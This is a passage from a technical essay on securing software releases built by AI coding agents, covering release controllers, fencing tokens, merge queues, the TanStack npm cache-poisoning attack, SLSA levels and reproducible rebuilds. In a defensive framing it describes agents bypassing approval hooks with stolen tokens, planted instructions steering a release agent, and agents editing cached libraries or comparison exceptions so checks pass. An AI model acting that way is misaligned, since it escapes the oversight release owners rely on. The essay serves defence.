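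The credentials also have to separate test from production. In Anthropic's lesson on deployment, the company runs a separate deployment server, with its own token, for each environment. Claude Code's permission rules can name a server and a tool but not the values passed to the tool. If one server handled every environment, a rule that let the agent call `release` for staging would also let it do so for production.

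The lesson's production arrangement is weaker than a separate controller in one respect. The agent makes the release call itself once a hook has confirmed the release manager's approval, so its job needs a production token. An agent that managed to read the token might call the server directly and bypass the hook. The server receives the change ticket with each request, so the company could have it check the approval too.

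Withholding secrets from the agent achieves little if the agent can deploy any code it wants. Code running on a server can read the server's secrets, so an agent that has never seen the payment service's key could release an image that reads the key and sends it elsewhere. With a separate controller and a deployment check, the agent would first have to get that code past a reviewer.

### How Forge's agents stopped deploying

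In August 2026 SmolForge stopped allowing the agents developing its hosting service, Forge, to deploy. SmolForge's *We Stopped Letting Feature Agents Deploy* describes several agents working in parallel on features such as the landing page and server rendering. Each agent could also update the main branch and release its own work, but first it had to find out which commit was newest, which version was live and whether another release was under way, so the agents kept exchanging this information.

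On 7 August, the logs of six tasks recorded 36 handoffs (messages passing work or information from one task to another) in 28 minutes and 43 seconds, an average of one every 48 seconds. The handoffs averaged 97 words. The total includes the human operator's intervention at the end, and a message that two tasks received counts twice. The main branch changed during a release twice in this period. The agents froze their releases, worked out the new state of production and sent it to every waiting task.

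One task was already supposed to manage releases, but it could only advise the other tasks, which could still deploy. The operator told it, "You have become the human release coordinator you were supposed to eliminate."

The operator then barred feature agents from deploying. They could edit, test and preview their work, and hand over an immutable candidate with its evidence. One release task would handle everything after that, including deployment. Of the six tasks, one was the release task, three finished soon afterwards, and two stopped with verified candidates that reached production later.

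At first the rule was only an instruction. Over the next day SmolForge enforced it in software, with a queue for merging changes and a single release controller. When SmolForge published its account, it had not yet finished limiting direct access to the hosting provider to emergencies.

Having one controller did not make releases reliable. SmolForge reconstructed 54 attempts by its production controller, and only 17 (31.5%) ended in a deployment. The attempts' durations add up to 13 hours and 39 minutes, though some attempts overlapped. About eight of those hours were spent promoting, verifying or rolling back releases, and about one was spent waiting for permission to change production. SmolForge doesn't say how many attempts came before the new rule, so the 31.5% does not measure the rule's effect.

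All 13 attempts that affected eight or more components failed. Of the remaining 41, 17 succeeded, and in a later period of narrower releases, seven out of ten did. One possible reason is that each additional component adds another chance of failure. If each component had a 90% chance of updating without trouble, independently of the others, a release of eight would succeed 43% of the time (0.9^8). But SmolForge also had faulty policies, network failures and build machines that reset, so the number of components was probably not the only cause.

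This is one operator's own account of a change made without a comparison group. The tasks differed in scope, and some were nearly finished when the rule took effect. Coordination trouble, not an attack, prompted the change, so the case provides little evidence of how well the arrangement would hold against a hijacked agent. It does suggest that agents that share the power to release can spend much of their effort negotiating over it.

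### When an old controller wakes up

If the only release controller crashes, nobody can release anything, so a company may keep a second copy ready. The company then has to prevent both copies from changing production at once. A common method is to use a lease, which gives one controller the right to act for a limited time. Each lease comes with a fencing token, a number that increases with every new lease.

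Suppose controller A stalls when it is about to release D1, perhaps because its machine has run out of memory. Controller B takes over and releases D4, an image that fixes a crash.

| Time | Event | Highest token production has accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A receives a 60-second lease with token 41 | 40 |
| 12:00:50 | A confirms that its lease is still valid, then stalls | 40 |
| 12:01:00 | A's lease expires | 40 |
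| 12:01:05 | B receives a lease with token 42 | 40 |
| 12:01:10 | B releases D4 with token 42 | 42 |
| 12:01:40 | A resumes and orders the release of D1 with token 41 | 42 |

Production rejects A's order because its token, 41, is lower than 42. The lease alone would not have helped, because A had checked it before stalling and had no reason to check again. Without the token, D1 would have replaced D4 and brought the crash back.

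This works only if the system being changed checks the token. Production has to remember the highest token it has accepted and apply a rule like this one to every command, comparing the numbers and making the change as a single step:

```text
if token < highest:
    refuse the command
otherwise:
    highest = token
    carry out the command
```

Production would still accept an order from A that arrived between 12:01:05 and 12:01:10, because it would not yet have received token 42. B can prevent this by registering its token with production as soon as it gets the lease, before looking up which version is live.

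Many hosting providers have no place to store such a token. The company could put a small program in front of the provider, give that program the only production credential and have it check the tokens. In Forge, the programs that call the hosting provider must present the current token before they change anything. If Forge checks the token but the provider does not, one of these programs could still pass the check, stall, and send its command too late. Forge makes this less likely by also checking the live version just before the switch.

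B may also take over after A has made the change but before A has recorded it. SmolForge's deployment guide says that when Forge retries after a lost confirmation, it first checks which version is live. If it finds the intended version, it records the release without switching traffic again, and if it finds any other version, it stops.

Fencing tokens protect against late commands from honest controllers, but an attacker with the production credential could make up token 1,000,000 and lock out the real controller. Production should therefore accept only tokens that the lease service has signed.

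*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker kind of lease at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. The company's agents record their leases on GitHub, where two agents could both check, find no lease and start work. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the leases as a cooperative way to reduce duplicate work. That may be enough for deciding which agent writes a plan, but production needs a stricter lock.

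### Why test results go stale in a merge queue

Even with one controller, several agents may finish their changes at about the same time. Suppose C1 makes the invoice service round the tax once, on the total, while another agent's commit, C5, adds a discount that depends on each line's tax already being rounded. Each commit passes its tests on the current main branch. C5 merges first. Git then merges C1 without a conflict because the agents edited different files, but the combined program gets some discounted invoices wrong by a cent.

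C1's test results were accurate, but the tests ran on C1 without the discount. A merge queue handles this by ordering approved changes and testing each one together with everything ahead of it. The queue would combine C1 with the new main branch as commit M1, and the build platform would make an image from M1. If the tests on that image fail, C1 goes back to its agent. If they pass, the new image becomes the release candidate and the company discards D1.

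The queue also saves work. Suppose six tested changes are waiting and every agent repeats its tests whenever another change merges. The first merge triggers five retests, the second four, and so on, for 15 in total. A queue that tests each change once, when its turn comes, needs only five retests. It could also test all the waiting changes together in one run, but if that run failed, someone would have to find out which change caused the failure. Batching also puts more changes in each release, which caused problems at Forge.

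The invoice company's deployment policy requires a reviewer to approve the exact commit, and nobody has reviewed M1. Either a reviewer has to review M1, or the queue has to sign a statement that M1 combines approved commits and contains nothing else. The company would have to add an exception to its policy to accept the signed statement.

In July 2026, a review at MewDesign led to a new commit after the previous one had already passed its release to the test environment. The system cancelled the old commit's approval and evidence. About an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the automated tests on the new commit still referred to an earlier state of the target branch, and it stopped the change even though those tests had passed. Pang and colleagues present this as a single observed episode, which doesn't show how often the system catches stale evidence.

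SmolForge considered letting agents write to one shared directory and skipping automated tests until a batch was ready. It concluded that this would remove the evidence without resolving the conflict, because the last agent to write would overwrite the others' work. In Forge, only the queue can now update the main branch.

### A person approves each release

With a merge queue and a controller in place, the company still has to choose who authorises the controller to act. The most cautious choice is a person. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a framework for checking software made by agents, leaves the release decision to a human, who receives a report of what remains uncertain. A person can also make judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to change the tax calculation on the last day of the financial year.

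The main drawback of requiring human approval is delay. Pang and colleagues report the times for one change at MewDesign, where a person must approve both the plan and the exact commit before an agent may release it to the test environment. The plan waited 2 hours and 46 minutes for a valid approval, partly because the system rejected the first reply for containing extra words. The tested commit then waited 70 minutes. The two waits took up about 44% of the 8 hours and 59 minutes from plan to verified test release. MewDesign also keeps production releases under human control, which would add another wait.

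Release managers can also approve candidates out of habit. If agents produce 40 candidates a day and each one takes ten minutes to examine, the release manager needs six hours and 40 minutes a day to review them all. The manager will probably start approving candidates after a glance, and the company's records will look the same as before. *Trust but Verify?*, by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, describes human review capacity as already lagging behind the speed at which agents open pull requests.

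One answer is to ask people for approval less often. Eisenach and colleagues let agents act without asking when the system can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance. Anthropic likewise says its development process puts humans where they have the most influence. For the invoice service, a new colour on the help page is easy to reverse, but a new tax calculation is not, because the company cannot recall invoices that customers have already received.

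Shared accounts can undermine release approvals just as they undermine code review. MewDesign's automation writes to GitHub through a human's account, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub's authorship records cannot cleanly separate the automation's work from the human's.

### A controller applies fixed rules

A deterministic controller is an ordinary program that returns the same decision whenever it receives the same evidence. It can decide in seconds, and fatigue doesn't affect it. It also has no language model that a comment in the code could manipulate. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub is this kind of controller.

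The controller's weakness is that it checks only what somebody thought to write down. Koch argues that passing tests should not be enough to authorise a release, and that the decision should also depend on other things, including the requirements, the target environment and a rollback plan. The broker in He and Yu's paper rejects a proposal that lacks a rollback plan or uses an unapproved library. But if C1 breaks credit notes and no test covers them, a controller with all of these rules would still release D1.

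The controller also concentrates power. Before Forge's change, a hijacked feature agent could have released bad code. The change would make that harder, but anyone who took over the controller could change everything it manages, and a fault in it could delay every release. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends minimizing the code and credentials whose compromise would be catastrophic, and isolating them from code that agents write. A small controller fits that advice better than six agents with production credentials.

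The company can limit the damage further by using separate controllers for separate services and by keeping the deployment check and its signing keys out of the controller's reach. An attacker who took over the controller could then choose among approved images but could not start an unapproved one.

Agents also should not be able to change the controller without a person's approval, because an agent that can release a new controller can remove the rules. Forge releases its own code through its normal process, but a platform administrator tests each candidate and decides when to make it live.

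### A second agent manages releases

A second agent could read the change, the test results and recent error reports, and decide whether to release. It would be faster than a person and could notice problems that no rule covers, such as a database change that would make it impossible to return to D0.

But, as in code review, the second agent may share the first one's blind spots. If both agents read the bug report as concerning only ordinary invoices, neither will ask about credit notes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* similarly argues that if one system of agents writes both the software and its tests, a pass is no longer independent evidence. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* suggests a final evaluation on inputs the agent did not have during development. The invoice company could keep a set of old credit notes for this purpose.

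Planted instructions could also mislead a release agent. If that agent holds the production credential, one successful attack could be enough to release a bad image.

SmolForge concluded that a deployment agent may choose which candidates go together or explain a failure, but that only deterministic code should change production. In Eisenach and colleagues' system, the model that reviews risky actions has no tools. If the reviewer and the agent can't find a safer way to do the work, a human decides.

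For the invoice company, the safest use of a second agent is probably to let it object to a release but never authorise one. If it objects wrongly, a person has to review a harmless change. If a planted instruction stops it from objecting, the image still has to pass the controller's rules. The controller could then release routine changes by itself, and the release manager would decide whether to release any change that the agent objects to or that would be hard to undo.

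## What if the provenance is valid but the build was compromised?

The deployment check accepts D1's build record because a trusted platform signed it. The attack on the TanStack JavaScript libraries exploited that kind of trust. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. All 84 came from TanStack's own release pipeline with cryptographically valid provenance. According to GitHub's security advisory on the attack, *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026), the attacker had not changed the publishing workflow (the file of instructions for the release job).

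Installing one of these versions also ran a hidden program that collected passwords and keys. If the victim maintained other npm packages, the program published infected versions of those too. Snyk, a security company, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages in the whole wave. Grafana Labs, a software company, was among the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

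### Three protections that failed

Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem* for TanStack, dated the day of the attack, describes how the attacker got past the approval of outside code, the separation between test and release jobs, and the protection of the release credential.

A maintainer normally had to approve automated jobs for a pull request from a new contributor. TanStack's ordinary tests waited for this approval, which never came. But a workflow that measured package sizes used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which skips the approval and runs the job in the project's own security context. The job built the code in the pull request, so the attacker's program ran in that context. The workflow's author had seen some of the danger and meant the job to have read-only permissions, but those permissions did not cover the build cache, which used a separate credential.

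The cache kept downloaded libraries so later jobs could start faster, and the release job used the same cache. At 11:29 the attacker's program saved altered libraries under the name that the release job would look for. Two minutes later the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it, but the altered libraries stayed in the cache.

At 19:15 a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered libraries, and the malicious code in them ran. TanStack had given the job permission to request a short-lived identity token so it could publish to npm without a stored password. The malicious code took the token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages. The job's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. Another merge a minute later started a second release job, and the malicious code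 published the second set of packages in the same way.

Linsley wrote before the investigation had finished and still wanted to confirm from the logs that the pull request job had used the cache. SLSA's later analysis gives the same sequence of events, but it relies mainly on the postmortem and the advisory, so it is not independent confirmation.

None of the weaknesses was new. A researcher had described this kind of cache attack in 2024, and the program that took the token was a copy of the one in the tj-actions attack of March 2025. Filippo's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* gives the same trigger as the root cause of an earlier compromise of Nx, a build tool.

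### Was it Level 2 or Level 3?

Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, wrote that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. Snyk said the same, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated StepSecurity's claim. If they were right, the attack would have defeated SLSA's highest build level.

The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require the build platform to isolate builds from one another. The platform did not meet three of the isolation requirements that Level 3 adds.

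| Level 3 rule | How the attack broke it | What the rule would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses | The pull request job saved altered libraries for the release job | The malicious code could not have reached the release job through the cache |
| A build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build | The attacker's code survived the end of the pull request job and ran again in the release job | The code could not have reached the release job by any other leftover either |
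| A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance | The release job's token, which Sigstore accepts as proof of identity, was readable from inside the job | The attacker could not have obtained valid provenance for the malicious packages |

None of these rules would have stopped the pull request from running the attacker's program. SLSA does not assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe or whether its permissions are too broad.

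SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its published rules support its position. Version 1.2 contained all three rules six months before the attack, and SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, written for version 1.0, listed cache poisoning and the theft of signing secrets as threats that Level 3 addresses. The Level 3 label was therefore wrong. Kurmi's warning still holds for anyone who checks only that a package has valid provenance, because the malicious packages would have passed that check.

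The stolen token let the attacker both publish on npm and get a signing certificate. The Level 3 rule on secrets protects the signing. If the attacker had stolen only the permission to publish, the packages would still have reached npm, but without valid provenance, so users who required provenance could have rejected them.

A company can also aim for SLSA Level 3 and overlook the build cache. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, this moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. If that workflow loaded a poisoned cache before building, it would sign an accurate record of a bad build. A useful test from SLSA's specification is that the output must be the same whether or not the build uses the cache.

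### The failed runs that published packages

A user's policy that required the expected builder, repository, workflow and branch for TanStack packages would have accepted the malicious ones, because they came from a TanStack release job on the main branch. The source commits were also genuine.

The invoice company's policy would have blocked them because they had no passing test result and no release manager's approval, neither of which npm required. TanStack's postmortem notes that once a project has set up publishing by token, any code in the workflow can publish without a review of the individual release.

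npm has since added such a review. With staged publishing, introduced in May 2026, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, according to GitHub, which runs npm. Projects have to switch the feature on. A maintainer who received an unexpected request on 11 May might well have refused it, but a maintainer who had just merged a fix and was waiting for its release might have approved it without looking inside the package.

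There was another warning that nobody was checking. Both release jobs ended in failure, yet npm received new packages from both.

| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:20:39 | npm receives packages from the first job |
| 19:20:47 | The first job ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | npm receives packages from the second job |
| 19:26:20 | The second job ends in failure |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
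| About 21:00 | TanStack starts marking the versions as deprecated |

SLSA points out that standard verification tools do not check whether a job succeeded. TanStack had no alerts on its own publications and learned of the attack from outsiders.

SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have shortened the exposure by hours, but judging by the timeline, the gain would probably have been smaller. An alert at 19:20:47 would have come only about half an hour before the researcher's report. The cleanup would still have been slow, because npm did not let TanStack delete packages that other packages depended on. TanStack could only deprecate them and wait for npm to remove the files. If the alert had also blocked further publishing automatically, it would have had five and a half minutes to prevent the second set of packages.

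The times also show that npm could not have rejected the packages on arrival by checking whether the job had failed, because both jobs were still running. The invoice company can avoid this problem by refusing any image whose job has not finished successfully. D1's build record contains the run number, 4812, which the check can use to look up the outcome on the build platform.

This would catch only a clumsy attacker. TanStack considers it lucky that the malicious code broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the job's ordinary publishing step would have run and the release would have looked normal for longer.

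### When a coding agent is inside the build

The attacker who compromised TanStack needed a misconfigured trigger to get code into the build system. A coding agent often runs there already, because the company has asked it to run tests, fix builds and update libraries. The postmortem does not link a real agent to the attack, although the attacker listed the malicious commit's author under the invented name "claude".

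If an agent runs in the same job that builds D1, perhaps to write the release notes, it can change files before the platform packages them and may also be able to read the job's tokens. The build record would still list C1 and the company's platform. *Don't become the next Trivy*, the Eclipse Foundation's guide to protecting releases, says that in such cases the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build". The company should have the agent write the notes in a separate job that has no release credentials and passes nothing to the build.

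A shared cache can carry an agent's changes into a release even if the agent never touches the release job. Suppose a test of C1 fails because of a fault in the library that writes PDF files. The agent edits the downloaded copy of the library until the test passes, and the test job saves that copy to the cache. The next release build loads it. D1 now contains a modified library that no reviewer has seen, although the agent intended no harm and broke no rule it knew of.

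The invoice company's cache might not detect the change, even though cache names often include a hash. At TanStack, the hash covered the file that listed the libraries, not the libraries themselves, so the name stayed the same when the contents changed. D1's digest is computed from the image itself, so anyone can recompute it to check whether the image has changed.

Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* describes a related problem with caches that store finished builds. If a pull request and the main branch contain the same source files, their builds use the same cache entry, and whichever build finishes first fills it. Nx concludes that every contributor effectively has write access to production. An agent whose jobs can write to that cache could therefore affect a release without permission to merge.

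GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a change that would have blocked the cache step of the TanStack attack. Jobs that outsiders can trigger can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. Jobs started by a push, a schedule or a manual request keep write access. Companies often give their coding agents permission to push code or start jobs, so this change may not restrict those agents.

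Projects can now also set cache access for each workflow or job, according to GitHub. The invoice company could give jobs that run the agent's code read-only access and build releases without a cache. TanStack turned off all its caches, heise's *After cyberattacks* reports, and replaced the dangerous trigger with `workflow_run`. Replacing the trigger alone would not have been enough, because before GitHub's change, jobs started by `workflow_run` after an outsider's pull request could also write to the main branch's cache.

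The agent might also edit a workflow, adding an unsafe trigger or giving a job more permissions. Such a change can pass review and let an attacker into a release months later, when nobody connects the two. TanStack planned to name owners for its workflow folder and to scan every pull request for unsafe workflow settings. The scan seems especially useful for agents' changes, since a reviewer may not know which triggers are dangerous.

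In June 2026, GitHub made one of these mistakes harder to repeat by releasing a version of its source-fetching step that, by default, blocks common patterns for running an outsider's code with the project's privileges (GitHub, 2026). It planned to add the same protection to older versions in July. Projects that refer to the step by a movable version tag get the fix automatically, but projects that pin it to a commit, which protects them from attacks on tags, have to update the pin themselves.

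### Harmful code that isolation lets through

An isolated platform would have kept the agent's modified PDF library out of D1. But SLSA Level 3 is meant only to ensure that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". If reviewers approve C1 without noticing a line that copies invoices to an outside address, a Level 3 platform will still build that line into D1.

Malicious libraries can enter the same way. Suppose the invoice service used a TanStack library on its web pages, and the agent updated it to the newest version at 19:30 on 11 May. The company's platform would have downloaded the malicious package and included it in the image, even if it had checked the package's provenance.

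Dependabot now waits until a new library version is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. That delay would have been long enough to avoid the compromised TanStack packages, which researchers reported within about half an hour. It applies only to Dependabot, so an agent that updates libraries on its own needs an equivalent rule. Version 12 of npm also stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user has approved them, which removes one way for a malicious library to take over a build job.

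### Building the same source twice

A company can look for a compromised build by having a second, independent platform build the same source. For the invoice service it would work like this:

1. The first platform builds D1 from C1, as before.
2. The second platform fetches C1 and the base image B1 itself. It uses its own machines, credentials and cache.
3. It follows the same build file and hashes the result.
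4. If the hash is D1, it signs a statement that it built D1 from C1.

The company can then add a condition to its deployment rule, where w is the second platform's statement and b is the original build record.

```text
w (rebuild)           Trusted(w, s)  and  subject(w) = d
                      and commit(w) = commit(b)
                      and builder(w) is not builder(b)
```

The first build took just under six minutes, so a second one running at the same time would hardly delay the release. The company still deploys the original D1.

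If both platforms produce D1, an attacker could have changed the image during the build only by making exactly the same change on both. SLSA calls such a result "verified reproducible". Under SLSA, a well-designed group of independent builders can meet all the requirements of the Build Levels, even if each builder alone is weaker. In the TanStack attack, a clean rebuild would have lacked the 2.3 MB file that the attacker added, so the packages would not have matched.

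If the hashes differ, the company doesn't know which platform has the problem, or whether there is a problem at all.

A simpler arrangement is to use the second builder's output and ignore the original. SLSA describes rebuilders that publish their own packages so that users avoid any compromise of the original pipeline. The outputs don't have to match, but users now depend on the rebuilder alone. For the invoice company, this would replace one build platform with another that could also be compromised.

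### Projects that rebuild public packages

Google's OSS Rebuild, announced in July 2025, does this work for packages that other people publish. According to its project page, it covers only the most popular packages on npm and the main registries for Python and Rust. According to Google's description, quoted by Willison (2025), the system works out how to build a package, builds it and compares the result with the published version. Before comparing, it removes differences that often have harmless causes, such as variations in archive compression. If the two match, it publishes the build instructions and a provenance record.

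At launch, OSS Rebuild had produced Build Level 3 provenance records for thousands of packages without any work by their publishers, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild*. It can detect code in a package that is missing from the public source, which fits the TanStack packages. Google argues that with separate rebuilds, a package's security no longer has to depend on the publisher's build system.

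A rebuild protects only users who wait for it. Someone who installed a TanStack package at 19:21 would have had their passwords stolen before most rebuilders could have started. StepSecurity's package scanner, not a rebuild, detected the attack.

The Go programming language has had a form of independent checking for longer. Most users download Go packages from a shared server that builds each package from its public source. SLSA notes that people trust this server because anyone can reproduce its packages, and because a checksum database ensures that everyone gets the same file for the same address. Go packages are easy to reproduce because they contain source code, whereas D1 contains compiled programs and system files, which vary more from build to build.

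### When two honest builds differ

Rebuilt container images rarely match the originals without special effort, as tests by Solarin and by Malka and colleagues showed. For npm packages, OSS Rebuild reported "thousands" of successes at its launch but not the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from that figure. Packages usually contain fewer files than images, so they probably match more often.

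At Solarin's rates, if the invoice company compared the digests of 100 honest images, about 97 would fail. Even with standardised timestamps, about 79 would still fail. Engineers would soon stop investigating these failures, and a failure caused by a real attack would look the same as the others.

The company must therefore make its build reproducible before it can rely on the comparison. It would pin the base image and every library by digest, set a fixed timestamp, and keep logs out of the image. Some compilers also produce different output from the same source, so the company may need to change their settings. This takes time, but it is much easier for a company that controls one build file for one service than it was for Solarin, who tried to build other people's projects unchanged.

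The alternative is to ignore differences that seem harmless, as OSS Rebuild does. Someone then has to decide what counts as harmless, and an attacker could hide code in whatever the comparison leaves out. The comparison rules also need protection from the coding agent. An agent asked to fix a failing comparison might add the differing file to the list of exceptions, so later checks would ignore it. If the company accepts a match that ignores some differences, the signed statement should name both digests and the version of the comparison rules, because the second platform did not produce D1.

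### When both builders make the same bad image

The two platforms may both be compromised. SLSA gives the example of rebuilders that all run the same pipeline software. If an attacker can exploit a flaw in that software by sending a build request, one request can compromise all of them. The rebuild condition in the deployment rule requires two different builder names, but different names don't guarantee that the platforms use different software or have separate caches and administrators. An agent that administers both platforms could alter both builds.

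To have private software like the invoice service rebuilt independently, SLSA says that the owner must either give outside rebuilders access to the source, which many companies would refuse, or run several independent platforms itself, which is "likely prohibitively expensive". A company may be able to afford a second hosted build service for one important program, but the service's operator could read the source.

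Both platforms will also reproduce anything bad in their inputs. If the build file downloads a malicious TanStack package, both images will contain it. If C1 sends invoices to an outside address, both platforms will produce the same D1, which will also send them there. Filippo's survey includes an attack whose root cause was that control of a project had passed to the wrong person. Release files that nobody could reproduce were a contributing factor. Reproducible releases would have made that attack harder to hide, but the wrong person would still have controlled the source.

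Rebuilding does force such an attacker to put the harmful code in the source or in a library the build uses. For the invoice service, the line that copies invoices would have to appear in C1, where a reviewer might see it before the release and an investigator can find it afterwards.

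## What should the check do when part of the provenance is missing?

Suppose the coding agent updates the library that writes the invoice service's PDF files. The build record for D1 is complete, but the new version of the library has no record. Its maintainer may never have published one, or somebody may have uploaded the version with a stolen password. The missing record looks the same in both cases, and the company has to decide how its deployment check should handle it.

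### Why gaps are normal

SLSA grades each artefact separately from its dependencies. If they were graded together, according to SLSA, work would have to start at the far end of the supply chain, with the least risky components, and everyone else would have to wait.

Many artefacts also predate provenance records. npm introduced provenance in 2023, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), and PyPI (2024), the main registry for Python packages, announced its equivalent in November 2024. A library last updated in 2021 therefore has no record, and its maintainer would probably have to publish a new version to get one.

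*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, across npm, PyPI and the main Rust and Ruby registries. Coverage is better among actively maintained packages. Among npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random sample. PyPI (2025) counts uploads instead of packages and reports that 17% of them included an attestation in 2025. These figures cover package registries, not the container registries that hold base images like B1, so they don't show how likely B1 is to have a record.

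Companies also may not know what provenance records they have. In a survey by Cloudsmith, which sells artefact storage, 53% of respondents said they would need significant manual effort to report the versions, origins and attestations of their artefacts, according to ITPro's *Developers are slacking on AI-generated code safety*.

### Agents rarely look at the records that exist

In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked coding assistants to install six research programs. Most copies came with evidence such as a signed release, a build attestation or an SBOM, and some signatures came from the wrong signer. The assistants opened any of this evidence before installing in only nine of 1,920 planned trials with three models. They never ran a command to verify it in those trials or in 194 more with three other models. Requiring the assistants to ask for approval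 made no measurable difference, although a script granted every request.

The test containers had no network connection, which may have prevented some kinds of verification, and six research programs are a small sample. But the assistants rarely even opened a file, so Shan concludes that the program running the assistant has to do the verification.

Agents do not seem to be removing such checks from release systems. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that agents made to files that automate builds and releases. Only 23 mentioned a program for verifying signatures, and none of those removed the verification or made it optional. But with so few checks in place, the agents had little to remove.

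### Five kinds of gap

A missing record is stronger evidence of a problem when the company had reason to expect one. The invoice company's platform signs a record for every build, so an image without one probably came from elsewhere, or the record store has failed. SLSA advises against treating the image as genuine on the grounds that only the platform can write to the registry, because access settings are hard to get right and tend to change. For a public library that has never had a record, the absence is almost no evidence either way.

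A record may exist but lack a field. If D1's record names the platform but not the commit, the company knows which platform built the image but not which source it used. The company could look up run 4812 in the platform's log and have the platform sign a corrected record. It should not let the agent fill in the commit, because the value would then be only the agent's claim.

Programmers can easily write a check that accepts a missing field by accident. The first of these two rules admits a record with no commit:

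```text
unsafe: if the record lists a commit and nobody approved it, refuse
safe:   if the record lists no commit, or nobody approved it, refuse
```

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes this fault in a program that checks claims about AI agents. An outside engineer replaced an evidence file with the word `null`, and the program compared nothing, found no mismatch and reported a pass. Hill then disabled each of the program's 112 refusals in turn, and the tests still passed for 75 of them. This is one person's study of their own software, but Sigstore's widely used verification tool, cosign, had a similar flaw in 2022. It could report success when an image had no attestation of the requested type, as long as it had a valid one of another type. The invoice company should therefore test its check with incomplete records as well as forged ones.

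A record can fail verification because its signature is wrong or because the company can't check the signature. A wrong signature means that the record changed after it was signed or that a different key signed it. If the company lacks the public key or can't reach a service it needs, the record gives no more assurance than a missing one. PyPI found that neither it nor its users could verify many of the old signatures on its packages. PyPI now rejects an attestation at upload if its signature doesn't verify.

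A stale record was accurate when somebody signed it, but the facts may have changed since. Staleness mostly affects vulnerability scans and tests rather than build records, although the company may later learn that the platform that produced a build record was compromised.

When two records contradict each other, at least one is wrong or they describe different things. If one names C1 as the source of D1 and another names C9, the cause may be harmless. Solarin and colleagues found release jobs that edit the source, for instance to raise the version number, then commit the edit and build from the new commit. The provenance names the commit that started the job rather than the one used to build the package. The check still shouldn't pick whichever record satisfies the policy, because an attacker could have added that record.

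### Refuse, rebuild, quarantine or make an exception

The company can refuse the artefact and keep running the old version. It can rebuild the software from a known commit, which produces a fresh record. It can quarantine the artefact, keeping it out of production while someone investigates or a waiting period passes. Or it can grant a dated exception, which lets one artefact through until a fixed day.

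| Gap | Refuse | Rebuild | Quarantine | Dated exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Best for the company's own images | Easy for its own software, often fails for public libraries | Useful for new public releases | For one exact older version |
| Missing field | If the policy needs the field | Can supply the commit if the digests match | While someone consults the platform's log | If other signed evidence gives the value |
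| Cannot be verified | Always, if the signature is wrong | Helps if the signer's key is lost | While a service is unavailable | Never for a wrong signature |
| Stale | Until the test or scan runs again | Little help, because the new image also needs tests | While the test or scan runs | For a rollback during a fault |
| Contradictory | Until someone explains the conflict | Can show which commit produces the digest | Best first step, keeping every record | Risky, because nobody knows which record is true |

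Refusing releases with missing provenance can block popular packages. Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has had an optional rule that blocks any package version with weaker evidence than an earlier version. When Santos-Grueiro turned the rule on, pnpm could not install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages or 76 of 997 recently updated ones.

One security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In 2023 the maintainers of the semver library fixed a vulnerability in their newest version and published it with provenance. A month later they published the same fix for an older version by hand, without provenance, so pnpm's rule refuses it as a possible takeover.

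The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, all published with stolen credentials. This count assumes that releases no longer available had lacked evidence. The rule missed the other 24 because their packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, since pnpm checks what kind of evidence exists but not which repository it names.

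Rebuilding a public library often fails because nobody knows which commit to use. The automated system built by Solarin and colleagues completed 50.9% of rebuilds for npm packages without provenance. Of those, 52.9% matched the published package, even with certain differences in files that don't run ignored, so only about 27% of the packages passed (0.509 × 0.529). The same calculation gives 32% for PyPI. Packages with provenance did much better, but mostly because their maintainers had better build habits. The recorded commit added at most 3.6 percentage points.

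The invoice company knows its own commits, so it can rebuild its images and test them. It may not have to rebuild many. When Forge replaced an older release system, 807 records connected the old system to the new one. Forge found that 795 belonged to inactive software and could be removed, 12 belonged to active applications that needed a fresh build from their exact commit, and none blocked the change. Forge did not yet have to protect existing customers' releases, so an established company would probably find more active software among its old records.

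Quarantine works well against stolen credentials because people usually find the malicious release quickly. The releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, regardless of the evidence attached to them, but it would also delay an urgent security fix by a day.

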